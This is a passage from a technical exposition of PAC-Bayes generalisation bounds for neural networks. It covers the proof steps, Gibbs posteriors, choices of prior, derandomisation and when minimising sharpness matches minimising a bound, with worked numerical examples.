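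3. **Change of measure.** For every Q, Q[Δ]/λ ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln Z. There is no probability over samples in this step. It is true for each sample separately, however we chose Q.
4. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z ≤ 1/(8nλ²) + ln(1/δ). Substituting this into step 3 and multiplying by λ gives the bound.

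Step 3 follows from an identity. For any bounded function h of the weights, let P_h be the prior reweighted by e^h, with density proportional to p(w)e^(h(w)). Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q||P_h) = KL(Q||P) − Q[h] + ln P[e^h].

The left-hand side is never negative, so Q[h] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln P[e^h], and setting h = Δ/λ gives step 3.

The more familiar union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the predictors we might choose, which is useless for a continuum of weights. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the change of measure replaces the union bound by relating every Q to the single prior P, so we apply Markov's inequality only once, to Z. With finitely many predictors, the two approaches agree. If P is uniform over M predictors and Q picks one of them, the KL divergence is ln M, which is the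 term a union bound would add.

The proof uses the prior's independence of the data only in step 2. If we ignored this condition and let both P and Q put all their probability on the trained weights, the KL divergence would be zero. For the CIFAR-10 network that fitted random labels, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root form would then give an upper bound on the error of less than 1%, although the true error is about 90%. The change of measure and Markov's inequality would still hold, but the bound on the average of Z would fail. Step 2 needs that average to be at most e^0.025 when λ = 0.01, but the gap Δ is about 0.9 for essentially every sample, which makes Z about e^90.

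### The Gibbs posterior

The same identity gives the Q that minimises Catoni's bound. Only Q[L] + λKL(Q||P) depends on Q. Setting h = −L/λ and rearranging,

Q[L] + λKL(Q||P) = λKL(Q||P_h) − λ ln P[exp(−L/λ)].

The last term does not involve Q, and the KL divergence on the right is smallest, at zero, when Q = P_h. The minimiser is therefore the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to

p(w) exp(−L(w)/λ).

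At a low temperature, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss, and at a high temperature it stays close to the prior. If L is the average negative log-likelihood, a temperature of λ = 1/n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Catoni's bound is poorly suited to this temperature even when the loss is bounded, because its last term is then 1/8 however large the sample.

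Substituting the Gibbs posterior into the bound gives

−λ ln P[exp(−L/λ)] − λ ln δ + 1/(8nλ).

This average over the prior is generally intractable for a network with millions of weights, so researchers minimise the bound over a simpler family of distributions, usually Gaussians.

### An example with two predictors

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example simple enough to work by hand, with two classifiers and 500 training examples. Classifier A makes no training errors, and classifier B gets half the examples wrong. The prior gives each classifier a probability of ½, and we set λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

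The Gibbs posterior weights A and B in the ratio 1 to e^(−50), so it picks A almost every time. The bound has three parts:

- −λ ln P[exp(−L/λ)] = −0.01 × ln((1 + e^(−50))/2) ≈ 0.007
- −λ ln δ = 0.01 × ln 20 ≈ 0.030
- 1/(8nλ) = 1/40 = 0.025

The total is 0.062, so the error of the randomised classifier is at most 6.2% with 95% confidence. Choosing between the two classifiers contributes 0.007, which is λ times a KL divergence of ln 2. The other two parts would remain even if we had fixed a single classifier in advance. For the same posterior, the square-root form gives a bound of 8.7% and the Langford-Seeger form gives 1.5%, so the inverted form is again much tighter at zero training error.

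Classifiers drawn from this prior have an average training error of 25%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare it with a prior that puts all its probability on one classifier with a training error of 10%. The second prior is better on average, but its bound is worse, at 0.155. The posterior must equal the prior in this case, because moving any probability to another classifier would make the KL divergence infinite. The bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to good predictors, so the prior's average performance can be misleading.

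### Four kinds of prior

The proof requires P to be independent of the sample that we use to compute Q[L]. This allows more choices of P than the phrase "fixed in advance" suggests. To compare these choices, we can consider a training procedure that picks one of 1,024 predictors. It picks predictor A on half of all possible training samples and predictor B on the other half.

**A prior fixed in advance** uses no information about the task's data. In the example, the KL divergence from the uniform prior is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whichever predictor training produces. For neural networks, the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero or on the random initialisation, which is allowed because it does not depend on the training sample.

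**An oracle prior** depends on the distribution that produces the data, but not on the particular sample. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, define it as P* = E_S[Q(S)], the average of the posteriors that the training procedure would produce across all possible samples. In the example, P* gives A and B a probability of ½ each, and the KL divergence falls to ln 2, or 0.7 nats. In general,

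E_S[KL(Q(S)||P)] = E_S[KL(Q(S)||P*)] + KL(P*||P).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the sample and the learned weights. It is the smallest average KL divergence possible with a prior chosen without the sample. The second term is the increase in the average KL divergence from using a prior other than P*.

An oracle prior is valid, but we can't normally compute it because it depends on the unknown distribution. Catoni found a way around this for one such prior, which reweights P by exp(−βR(w)) and so favours weights with low population risk. Alquier explains that, with high probability, quantities computed from the sample bound the KL divergence to this prior.

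**A prior chosen from a list** may depend on the whole sample if we fix the list before seeing the data. With K priors, we prove the bound for each with failure probability δ/K. By the union bound, all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so we can use whichever prior gives the smallest bound. This adds ln K to the KL divergence in the bound, which is only 13.8 nats for a million priors.

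The list can also be infinite if later entries get smaller failure probabilities. Dziugaite and Roy chose the variance of their Gaussian prior from the values s0² = c·exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., with b and c fixed. Giving the j-th value a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²) makes the total δ. The 100th value then adds 9.7 nats, which is negligible with tens of thousands of examples. A list works well for a single number such as a variance, but not for the prior's centre. Allowing just two values for each coordinate gives 2^d centres and adds d ln 2 nats. For the Inception network of the random-label experiments, this would add over 1.1 million nats, with only 50,000 examples.

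**A prior learned from part of the data** avoids this drawback. We split the sample, use the first m examples to choose P, and compute Q[L] only on the other n − m. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting Langford-Seeger bound, which has the same form as before but with n − m in place of n throughout. Unlike with an ordinary test set, the posterior may still depend on all n examples.

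If the first m examples in our imaginary problem are enough to predict whether training will end at A or B, a prior learned from them can have a KL divergence of zero, but the rest of the bound must then use only the remaining examples. At zero training error the Langford-Seeger bound is roughly the KL divergence divided by the number of examples, so giving half the data to the prior helps only if it cuts the KL divergence by more than half. This can happen when early examples have a disproportionate influence on the final weights. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a problem of this kind in which even the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound, while a prior learned from the early examples does not.

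The prior can also use the whole sample without a list if stability replaces independence. Stability means that changing one example barely changes P. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems (2022)* sets out a 2018 result by Dziugaite and Roy for differentially private priors. Such a prior is chosen at random, and changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^η. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 6.5 nats for η = 0.01. For η = 1 it is over 25,000 nats, which alone puts the square-root bound above 50%.

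Rivasplata and colleagues generalise the idea to allow any data-dependent prior, provided we can bound the average of Z in some other way. They bound this average for a Gibbs prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−γL(w)) relative to a fixed base distribution. If we also use this prior as the posterior, their bound on the gap for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 is 4.5 percentage points at γ = √n. At γ = n, where the prior follows the sample much more closely, the bound is about 400% and therefore vacuous.

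### From a random predictor to a single network

All three forms bound Q[R], the average risk of networks drawn from Q. This is the risk of a predictor that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, whereas people normally deploy a single trained network. Suppose Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, and Q[R] is at most 5%. By Markov's inequality, a network drawn from Q has at least a 50% chance of having an error of 10% or less, but the error of w itself could be higher. We also cannot shrink Q to the single point w, because its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior would be infinite.

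The simplest remedy is to average the predictions of the networks in Q. If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as squared loss is, the averaged predictor has a risk of at most Q[R] by Jensen's inequality. For classification we can take a majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of Q is wrong too, so the error of the vote is at most 2Q[R]. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) develops a more general way to get guarantees for one predictor and applies it to majority votes. Its bounds for single classifiers are up to a factor of 2 tighter than popular alternatives, though the classifiers are sometimes less accurate. An average or a vote over many networks is still a different predictor from the single network that SGD produced.

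Another option is to bound the risk of one draw from Q. Alquier proves that, for a training procedure fixed in advance,

R(w) ≤ L(w) + λ ln(q(w)/p(w)) − λ ln δ + 1/(8nλ)

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of w. The log-ratio of the densities at w replaces its average, the KL divergence.

Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, use a bound of this type for ordinary training. Gradient descent is deterministic once we have drawn the initial weights, so they take the distribution of the initial weights as P and the resulting distribution of the final weights as Q. In the limit of very small steps, training for a time T from w₀ to w_T gives

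ln(q(w_T)/p(w_T)) = ln(p(w₀)/p(w_T)) + ∫ tr(H(w_t)) dt,

where H is the Hessian of the training objective and the integral runs from 0 to T. Where the trace is positive, neighbouring paths converge and the density of Q rises. Flatter paths therefore give smaller bounds. The bound grows without limit under long training, because Q collapses onto the minima, and T must be fixed in advance or chosen from a list.

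One can also keep the Gaussian Q and show that the network at its centre behaves much like networks made by adding noise to its weights. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (Banerjee, Chen and Zhou, 2020) does this with margins. The margin of a correct prediction is the amount by which the right class outscores the others, and noise in the weights rarely changes a prediction with a large margin. The bound replaces the training error with the share of training examples whose margin is below a threshold γ, and adds a term that shrinks as γ grows. The bound for ReLU networks requires a larger margin because noise can switch units on or off.

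We can write the cost of moving from Q to its centre w exactly:

R(w) − L(w) = (Q[R] − Q[L]) + (Q[L] − L(w)) − (Q[R] − R(w)).

PAC-Bayes bounds control Q[R] − Q[L]. The difference Q[L] − L(w) is the expected sharpness of the training loss at w, and Q[R] − R(w) is the same quantity for the population risk. If noise in the weights raises the population risk on average at least as much as it raises the training loss, the same bound holds for the single network's gap, R(w) − L(w). We can't check this condition from the training sample alone. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) instead bounds the difference between the two sharpness terms for smooth losses and networks. Its bound contains flatness terms that depend on the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.

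## When minimising sharpness is the same as minimising a PAC-Bayes bound

Minimising sharpness is the same as minimising a PAC-Bayes bound if we compare minima that have equal training loss and lie equally far from the centre of a fixed prior. Accounts of flat minima often treat the two as the same, but if the distances differ, the flatter of two minima can have the worse bound.

### The equivalence for a fixed noise level

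Let the prior P be N(w0, s0²I) and let the posterior Q be N(w, s²I), where w is the trained network and s² is the same for every network we compare. By the definition of expected sharpness,

Q[L] = L(w) + expected sharpness at w.

The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is

KL(Q||P) = ‖w − w0‖²/(2s0²) + (d/2)(s²/s0² − 1 − ln(s²/s0²)).

Only the first term depends on w. All three forms of the bound therefore depend on the trained network through its training loss, expected sharpness and distance from w0, and they get worse as any of these rises. If two minima have the same training loss and distance from w0, the one with lower expected sharpness has the lower bound. This holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and requires no approximation to the shape of the loss surface.

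A small bound also implies a flat region. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) explains that if Q has some spread and its average loss is low, nearly all the networks around its centre must have low loss. Since the loss is never negative, the expected sharpness at w cannot exceed Q[L]. A flat minimum does not guarantee a small bound, however, because it can lie far from w0.

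### Letting the noise follow the curvature

A network may tolerate a lot of noise in one direction and very little in another, so using a single noise level usually gives a looser bound than necessary. Suppose Q has its own variance s_i² in each direction. We assume w is a minimum and the loss around it is quadratic, with curvatures h_i ≥ 0. P has the same width in all directions, so we can take the eigenvectors of the Hessian as our axes. We can then derive the best variances from Catoni's form in four steps.

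1. The average training loss under Q is L(w) + ½Σh_i s_i².
2. The KL divergence is ‖w − w0‖²/(2s0²) + ½Σ(s_i²/s0² − 1 − ln(s_i²/s0²)).
3. We add λ times the KL divergence to the average loss and set the derivative with respect to s_i² to zero. This gives 1/s_i² = 1/s0² + h_i/λ.
4. With this variance, ½h_i s_i² + λs_i²/(2s0²) equals λ/2, which cancels the −λ/2 from the KL divergence. Only the logarithm remains in each direction.

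The bound becomes

L(w) + λ‖w − w0‖²/(2s0²) + (λ/2) Σ ln(1 + s0²h_i/λ) − λ ln δ + 1/(8nλ).

The first three terms are the fit, the distance from the prior's centre and the sharpness. The other two are the same for every minimum. Q is much narrower than the prior in directions with high curvature, but as wide as the prior in directions with no curvature, which therefore add nothing to the sharpness term.

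The sharpness term is a distinct measure of sharpness. When all the curvatures are small compared with λ/s0², it is close to (s0²/2)tr(H), the expected sharpness under noise as wide as the prior. When a curvature is large, doubling it adds only about (λ/2) ln 2 to the term, which is λ times half a bit. This matches the bit count of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, because doubling the curvature narrows the low-loss box by a factor of √2.

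So even at equal fit and equal distance, minimising the trace can differ from minimising this bound. A minimum with curvatures 1 and 0.5 is flatter than one with curvatures 2 and 0.01, both by trace (1.5 against 2.01) and by largest eigenvalue (1 against 2). But with λ = 0.01 and s0² = 1, its sharpness term is larger (0.043 against 0.030).

### The conditions

The equivalence between minimising the sharpness term and minimising the bound needs five conditions:

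- **Equal fit.** The minima have the same training loss, or differences too small to matter.
- **Equal distance.** They lie equally far from w0.
- **A fixed prior.** The same w0, s0² and λ apply to every minimum, and none of them depends on the training sample.
- **A valid quadratic approximation.** The loss is close to quadratic across the whole region where Q puts its probability.
- **A bounded loss.** Catoni's form, as stated here, needs a loss between 0 and 1.

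The quadratic condition is hard to meet because Q is widest where the curvature is lowest. *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization* (2019), which derives a PAC-Bayes bound for its own measure of flatness, states that the approximation requires the log-likelihood to have three derivatives and a single maximum in the region. ReLU networks can fail these requirements because they have kinks and their rescaling symmetry produces curves of equally good minima.

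The two-weight network from the discussion of rescaling, with loss ½(ab − 1)², shows how much this can matter. Let the prior be N(0, I) and λ = 0.01, and ignore that squared loss is unbounded. At (1, 1) the curvatures are 2 and 0, so the formula gives Q a variance of 1 in the flat direction and predicts that noise will raise the loss by 0.005. The true rise is 0.38, because the curve ab = 1 bends away from the straight line along which Q spreads. A variance of about 0.08 in that direction works much better, giving a total of 0.047 for fit, distance and sharpness, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.037.

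If the approximation is poor, the bound cannot be accurately expressed in terms of curvature, but the PAC-Bayes theorem still applies, because it holds for every Q. One can still choose the variances from the formula, estimate Q[L] by drawing networks from Q, and obtain a valid bound after allowing for sampling error.

Another mismatch arises because the bound requires a bounded loss. The training error lies between 0 and 1, but it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a predicted label changes, so its Hessian cannot measure flatness. Cross-entropy has a useful Hessian but no upper limit. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the classification error and take the curvature from a substitute loss. A stricter solution is to clip the cross-entropy, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and use the resulting loss for both the bound and the curvature.

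### A flat minimum with the worse bound

A model with two weights has two minima that fit the training data equally well. Again, λ = 0.01 and s0² = 1.

| | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Curvatures | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Squared distance from w0 | 1 | 16 |
| Distance term | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| Sharpness term | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| Sum | 0.051 | 0.087 |

The flat minimum has a hundredth of the curvature, but its bound is 0.036 larger. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the two constant terms add 0.055 to both sums. The flat minimum would have the smaller bound if its squared distance were below about 8.8.

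The order of the two minima also depends on the prior's variance, s0². With s0² = 10, distance matters less, and the sums become 0.070 for the sharp minimum and 0.032 for the flat one. The order switches at s0² ≈ 1.8. We can't use the training sample to decide which value is right, because we must fix the prior without it.

We could fix a list of variances in advance and use the best one for each minimum, as in the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy. The best values are about 0.5 for the sharp minimum and 8.9 for the flat one, which give 0.049 and 0.032. A list of ten variances adds λ ln 10, or 0.023, to both. The flat minimum now has the better bound, so the reversal in the table depends on using one prior variance for both minima. Tsuzuku and colleagues tune each layer's prior variance after training in this way, which is why their matrix-normalised sharpness is a product instead of a sum. The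 analogous product here, ‖w − w0‖√tr(H), is 1.41 for the sharp minimum and 0.57 for the flat one.

The reversal also depends on centring Q at the minimum. If we allow any centre, the best one for the flat minimum is halfway back to w0. The training loss there is 0.02 higher, but the distance term falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and the sum falls to 0.047, slightly below the sharp minimum's 0.051. However, this bound applies to networks around the halfway point, not around the minimum that training found. If the squared distance were above about 17.7, the sharp minimum would have the better bound even with the best centre for each.

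Distance from the prior's centre doesn't matter when the prior is centred on the trained weights w. Entropy-SGD, a training method that looks for wide valleys, in effect uses such a prior. It maximises the local entropy, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(−L/λ) under Gaussian noise around w. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) proves that this minimises a linear PAC-Bayes bound in which the centre of the prior moves with w. Local entropy is a pure flatness objective, so optimising flatness here is exactly the same as minimising the bound. But because the prior depends on the training sample, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold without a correction such as differential privacy.

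### Neyshabur and colleagues on sharpness and norm

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues argued on these grounds that sharpness alone cannot control generalisation. They wrote the square-root form of the bound as the sum of training loss, expected sharpness and a term containing ‖w‖²/(2s²), where s² is the noise variance. This expression requires a prior centred on zero with the same variance as the noise. Lowering s reduces the expected sharpness but raises the norm term, so a low value of just one of them does not guarantee a low bound.

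Neyshabur and colleagues trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. In part of the range they tested, the networks trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness than those trained on true labels, although they generalised far worse. The researchers then varied the noise level and plotted expected sharpness against the KL divergence. The curves for true labels were clearly lower. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, networks trained on random labels had a larger norm, and the difference grew with the number of examples.

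In another test, Neyshabur and colleagues produced bad minima by adding randomly labelled images to a training set of 10,000, and test error rose with the number they added. Sharpness alone did not track this rise well. The joint measure did better because, at a given expected sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger norms.

The joint measure failed to track test error when network size varied. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data. Test error kept falling as the network grew, but the joint measure fell only up to 128 units. So combining sharpness with a norm fixes some failures of sharpness but doesn't explain why larger networks generalise better.

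With cross-entropy loss, the weights keep growing if training continues after the network fits its data, so a larger norm may only reflect longer training. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide their norm measures by the margin. In the bound, continued training lowers the fit term and raises the distance term, so two networks that stopped at different points rarely meet the conditions for comparing them by sharpness alone.

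Neyshabur and colleagues did not choose a formula for combining the two quantities, because they considered the bound too loose to give the right weights. Jiang and colleagues also keep them separate in their collection of measures. One measure is based on ‖w − w0‖²/(4σ²), and another is 1/σ² alone, where σ is the largest noise level the network tolerates.

Flatness and a small norm can be compatible. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes a separate line of work that starts from the stability of training. Gradient descent with a large step size can settle only at minima that are flat enough, and in some models these minima also have small weights. Flatness can then serve as a proxy for the norm, but this requires a proof for each model.

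### A bound that loses the distance term

The bound that Ahmed and colleagues derived for their Fisher-geometric sharpness in 2026 shows what happens when a proof drops the distance. They write S for the sharpness tr(G⁻¹H) and state that the generalisation gap is at most

√((1/2n)(d²/(s0² S g) + ln(1/δ))),

where g is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix G. The distance from the initial weights does not appear.

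The proof starts from the usual Gaussians and includes ‖w − w0‖²/(2s0²) in the KL divergence. It then absorbs this term into a constant because the term does not depend on the posterior variance. This is valid when optimising the variance at one minimum, but the term varies between minima, and the final formula omits it. A later version of the bound, which makes a weaker assumption about gradient noise, omits the distance from the start. Neither version therefore justifies the claim that the flatter of two minima has the better guarantee, unless both are equally far from w0.

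There are further errors in the proof:

- **The logarithm.** The proof uses the inequality x − 1 − ln x ≤ x for the variance ratio x = s²/s0², and states that it holds for all positive x. It holds only for x ≥ 1/e, or about 0.37. At the sharp minimum in the table the best ratio is about 0.01, where the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 0.01. The discarded logarithm is the source of the sharpness term in the derivation above.
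- **The variance.** Without the logarithm, both terms that the proof minimises rise with s². The smallest value is therefore at s² = 0, where the true KL divergence is infinite. The positive "optimal" variance in the proof does not minimise the expression.
- **The direction.** Ahmed and colleagues say that the bound increases with S, so that flatter minima generalise better. But S is in the denominator, so the formula decreases as S rises.

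With G as the identity matrix, 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of 7 points for the sharp minimum in the table and 45 points for the flat one, whatever the distances. A ReLU network's rescaling symmetry also makes g zero, so the formula gives no finite bound for these networks. The bound therefore does not support the link between flatness and test performance, though these problems do not affect the measure's invariance or the experiments.

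### The marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians have their own quantity that combines fit, distance and curvature. The marginal likelihood Z of a model is the probability that it assigns to the training labels when its weights come from the prior. If L is the average negative log-likelihood, the labels have probability exp(−nL(w)) under weights w, so

Z = P[exp(−nL)].

The marginal likelihood Z is the average that appears in the minimum of Catoni's bound with λ = 1/n, where the smallest possible value of Q[L] + λKL(Q||P) is −(1/n) ln Z. A higher marginal likelihood therefore gives a smaller bound. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) develop this equivalence in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* and say that Grünwald had mentioned it earlier.

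Catoni's later bound avoids the constant of 1/8 that his linear form has at this temperature. For a negative log-likelihood between 0 and b, that bound is

Q[R] ≤ (b/(1 − e^(−b))) (1 − (δZ)^(1/n)).

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020) restate the bound in essentially this form in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*. With n = 1,000, b = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bound on expected negative log-likelihood is 0.75 for a model with ln Z = −200 and 1.07 for a model with ln Z = −300. The model with the higher Z has the lower bound, but both bounds are about b times as large as −(1/n) ln Z, so the guarantee is loose when the range of possible losses is wide.

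The equivalence holds for the negative log-likelihood of networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior, not for the error of one network trained by SGD. If we use Z to choose among many models, we also need a union bound over them. The equivalence depends on the form of the bound too. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the KL divergence appears linearly in ln Z but under a square root in McAllester's bound. Suppose one model has Q[L] = 0.10 and KL/n = 0.10, and another has 0.15 and 0.05. They have the same marginal likelihood, but their square-root bounds are 0.32 and 0.31, ignoring the small logarithmic terms.

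Curvature enters through the Laplace approximation, which replaces the integral in Z with a Gaussian integral around one peak:

1. Find the weights w* that maximise p(w)exp(−nL(w)). With a Gaussian prior, this means minimising the training loss plus a penalty of ‖w − w0‖²/(2ns0²), which is ordinary weight decay when w0 = 0.
2. Approximate the logarithm of that product by a quadratic around w*. Its curvature in direction i is nh_i + 1/s0².
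3. Integrate the resulting Gaussian. Its volume is proportional to the product of 1/√(nh_i + 1/s0²) over all directions, so sharper peaks contribute less.

The result is

−(1/n) ln Z ≈ L(w*) + ‖w* − w0‖²/(2ns0²) + (1/2n) Σ ln(1 + ns0²h_i).

This is the earlier formula with λ = 1/n. It has the same three terms, so the marginal likelihood supports ranking minima by curvature alone no more than the bound does. The approximation also covers only one peak, whereas Z includes contributions from all of them.

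The marginal likelihood avoids one version of the rescaling problem. Banerjee and colleagues cite an argument by Smith and Le (2018) that it penalises sharp minima but does not change when we reparameterise the model. If we record the weights in new units, the prior density and the curvature both change, and the effects cancel in the integral. But rescaling a network while the prior stays fixed moves the weights relative to the prior. For the two-weight network with the N(0, I) prior and λ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.037 at (1, 1) and 0.55 at (10, 0.1), although both points compute the same function. Z is the same whichever point training finds, because its integral includes both.

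Valle-Pérez and Louis put the prior and posterior on functions instead of weights, so weights that compute the same function count together. Their bound contains the marginal likelihood but has no term for the curvature of the loss. They prove it for Bayesian neural networks and extend it to SGD on the evidence that SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian inference would give them.

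The marginal likelihood Z can also be read as a measure of learning speed. By the chain rule, ln Z is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label after learning from the examples before it. A model with a high Z therefore predicts new labels well after few examples. Ru and colleagues use a lower bound on this sum to replace Z with the losses on successive examples, which motivates their method of ranking architectures by the sum of their training losses. This argument assumes exact Bayesian updates, so it does not prove that the method works for networks trained with SGD.

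### Bounds that contain gradients

Flatness can also enter a bound through the gradients around the trained weights. At a flat minimum, the gradient stays small when we perturb the weights. *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima* (Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to derive bounds without assuming a quadratic loss. The bounds require two conditions on Q.

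The first is a Poincaré inequality with constant c, meaning that every suitable function f of the weights has variance at most c·Q[‖∇f‖²] under Q. A Gaussian with variance s² in every direction satisfies it with c = s².

The second condition, quadratic self-boundedness, limits how unevenly the loss is spread across examples. For each example z, let m(z) be the average loss on z over networks drawn from Q. The condition requires the population average of m(z)² to be at most C times Q[R], the population average of m(z). A loss between 0 and C always satisfies it, and some unbounded losses do too.

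The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average squared loss. For each example, this average is the variance of the loss over Q plus m(z)². The Poincaré inequality replaces the variance with a gradient term, and self-boundedness replaces the average of m(z)² with C·Q[R]. Moving Q[R] to the left-hand side gives, with a convenient choice of temperature,

Q[R] ≤ 2Q[L] + 2C(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n + (c/C)·E_z Q[‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖²],

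where ℓ(w, z) is the loss on example z and E_z is the average over new examples. When the training loss and the gradients are both close to zero, the KL divergence divided by n dominates, so the bound can fall at the faster rate of 1/n.

Flatness affects the bound through its last term. If w minimises the loss on every example, the gradient after a small perturbation u is about H_z u, where H_z is the Hessian for example z. With Gaussian noise, the last term is then about (s⁴/C) times the average of tr(H_z²). The bound still includes the KL divergence, which for Gaussians contains the distance from w0, so comparing minima by the last term alone again requires them to be equally far from w0.

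The gradient term uses new examples, so we can't compute it from the training sample. *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes Learning and Its Links to Flat Minima* (Haddouche, 2025) describes the requirement as flatness of both the training loss and the population risk. To get a computable version, Haddouche and colleagues assume that the gradients change smoothly and that their squared norms are self-bounded. The gradient term is then averaged over the training examples, and the KL divergence gets a larger multiplier.

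They tested the self-boundedness condition on a small convolutional network with MNIST and FashionMNIST, using a Gaussian Q with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The estimated C fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 during training. They conclude from this that reaching flat minima improves the generalisation of neural networks. The experiment supports much less, because it checks one assumption and does not evaluate the bound. If the prior has the same variance as Q, the KL divergence is 50 million times the squared distance the weights have moved. With 60,000 examples and C = 0.5, the KL term alone exceeds 1 once that distance exceeds 0.035.

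Haddouche and colleagues also have a result in which flatness controls the KL divergence itself. If P is Gaussian and Q is the Gibbs posterior, then in the notation used here

KL(Q||P) ≤ (s0²/(2λ²))·Q[‖∇L‖²].

The right-hand side of this inequality still depends on the distance ‖w − w0‖, through the gradient. At the peak of the Gibbs posterior, the slope of the training loss balances the pull of the prior, so ‖∇L‖ = λ‖w − w0‖/s0². Substituting this into the right-hand side gives the usual distance term, ‖w − w0‖²/(2s0²). For the flat minimum in the table, the inequality gives 2.5 nats, while the true value is 2.2. For the sharp minimum, it gives about 99 nats, while the true value is 4.1, so it greatly overstates the effect of high curvature.

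Their bound for a single network replaces the KL divergence with a squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn the prior P into Q. When Q is concentrated on one network, this is the average squared distance from that network to a draw from P. The bound assumes that the weights lie in a region of limited size, and it contains the difference between the gradients of the population risk and the training loss. Haddouche and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bound tends to zero as the sample grows.

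## Why a data-independent prior can give an uninformative bound

When we choose the prior without using the data, the KL divergence for a large neural network is often larger than the number of training examples, and the bound then gives almost no information about the error. Much of this looseness comes from using Gaussian distributions over a very large number of weights. Some would remain even with the best possible posterior and, for certain learning problems, even with the best possible prior too.

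### The cost of a million weights

With n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.05, the square-root form of the bound adds √((KL(Q||P) + 9.2)/120,000) to the training error. The bound is therefore vacuous once the KL divergence reaches about 120,000 nats, even at zero training error. For a network with a million weights, that is an average of only 0.12 nats per weight.

Let the prior be N(w0, s0²I) and the posterior N(w, s²I), and suppose for now that w = w0, so there is no distance to pay for. Each weight then adds ½(s²/s0² − 1 − ln(s²/s0²)) nats. With a million weights and zero training error, the bounds are:

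| s²/s0² | Nats per weight | KL divergence | Square-root bound | Langford-Seeger bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0027 | 2,700 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 96,600 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 701,300 | 2.4 | 0.99999 |

Halving the variance is enough to raise the square-root bound to 90%, the error of guessing among ten equally common classes. The Langford-Seeger bound can't exceed 100%, but at a ratio of 0.1 it is just as uninformative.

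Training also moves the weights, which adds ‖w − w0‖²/(2s0²) to the KL divergence. At a ratio of 0.5, the square-root bound reaches 100% when this term is about 23,400 nats, which corresponds to a typical movement of only 0.22s0 per weight. If the typical movement is s0, the term is 500,000 nats and the bound is 220%.

We could try to fix this by changing the prior's variance. A narrow prior makes the first cost small and the distance term large, while a wide prior does the opposite. With a list of variances like that of Dziugaite and Roy, we can balance the two. If the list is fine enough for us to use the best value, s0² = s² + ‖w − w0‖²/d, the KL divergence becomes

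(d/2) ln(1 + ‖w − w0‖²/(d s²)).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the average squared movement of a weight during training divided by the variance of the noise. For the square-root bound to be 10%, the typical movement must be less than 5% of the noise's standard deviation. The network would therefore have to keep fitting its training data under noise about 20 times as large as the typical movement of a weight.

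Letting the noise follow the curvature reduces the KL penalty, because directions that hardly affect the output then add almost nothing to it. If the remaining directions need a ratio of 0.1, a 10% square-root bound allows about 1,700 of them in a million, still ignoring distance. Flatness in nearly all directions therefore helps a great deal, but it does not reduce the distance from w0. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) says that the KL penalty becomes meaningful at practical scale once one optimises the prior along the training trajectory, which makes the prior depend on the data.

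### The effect of rescaling

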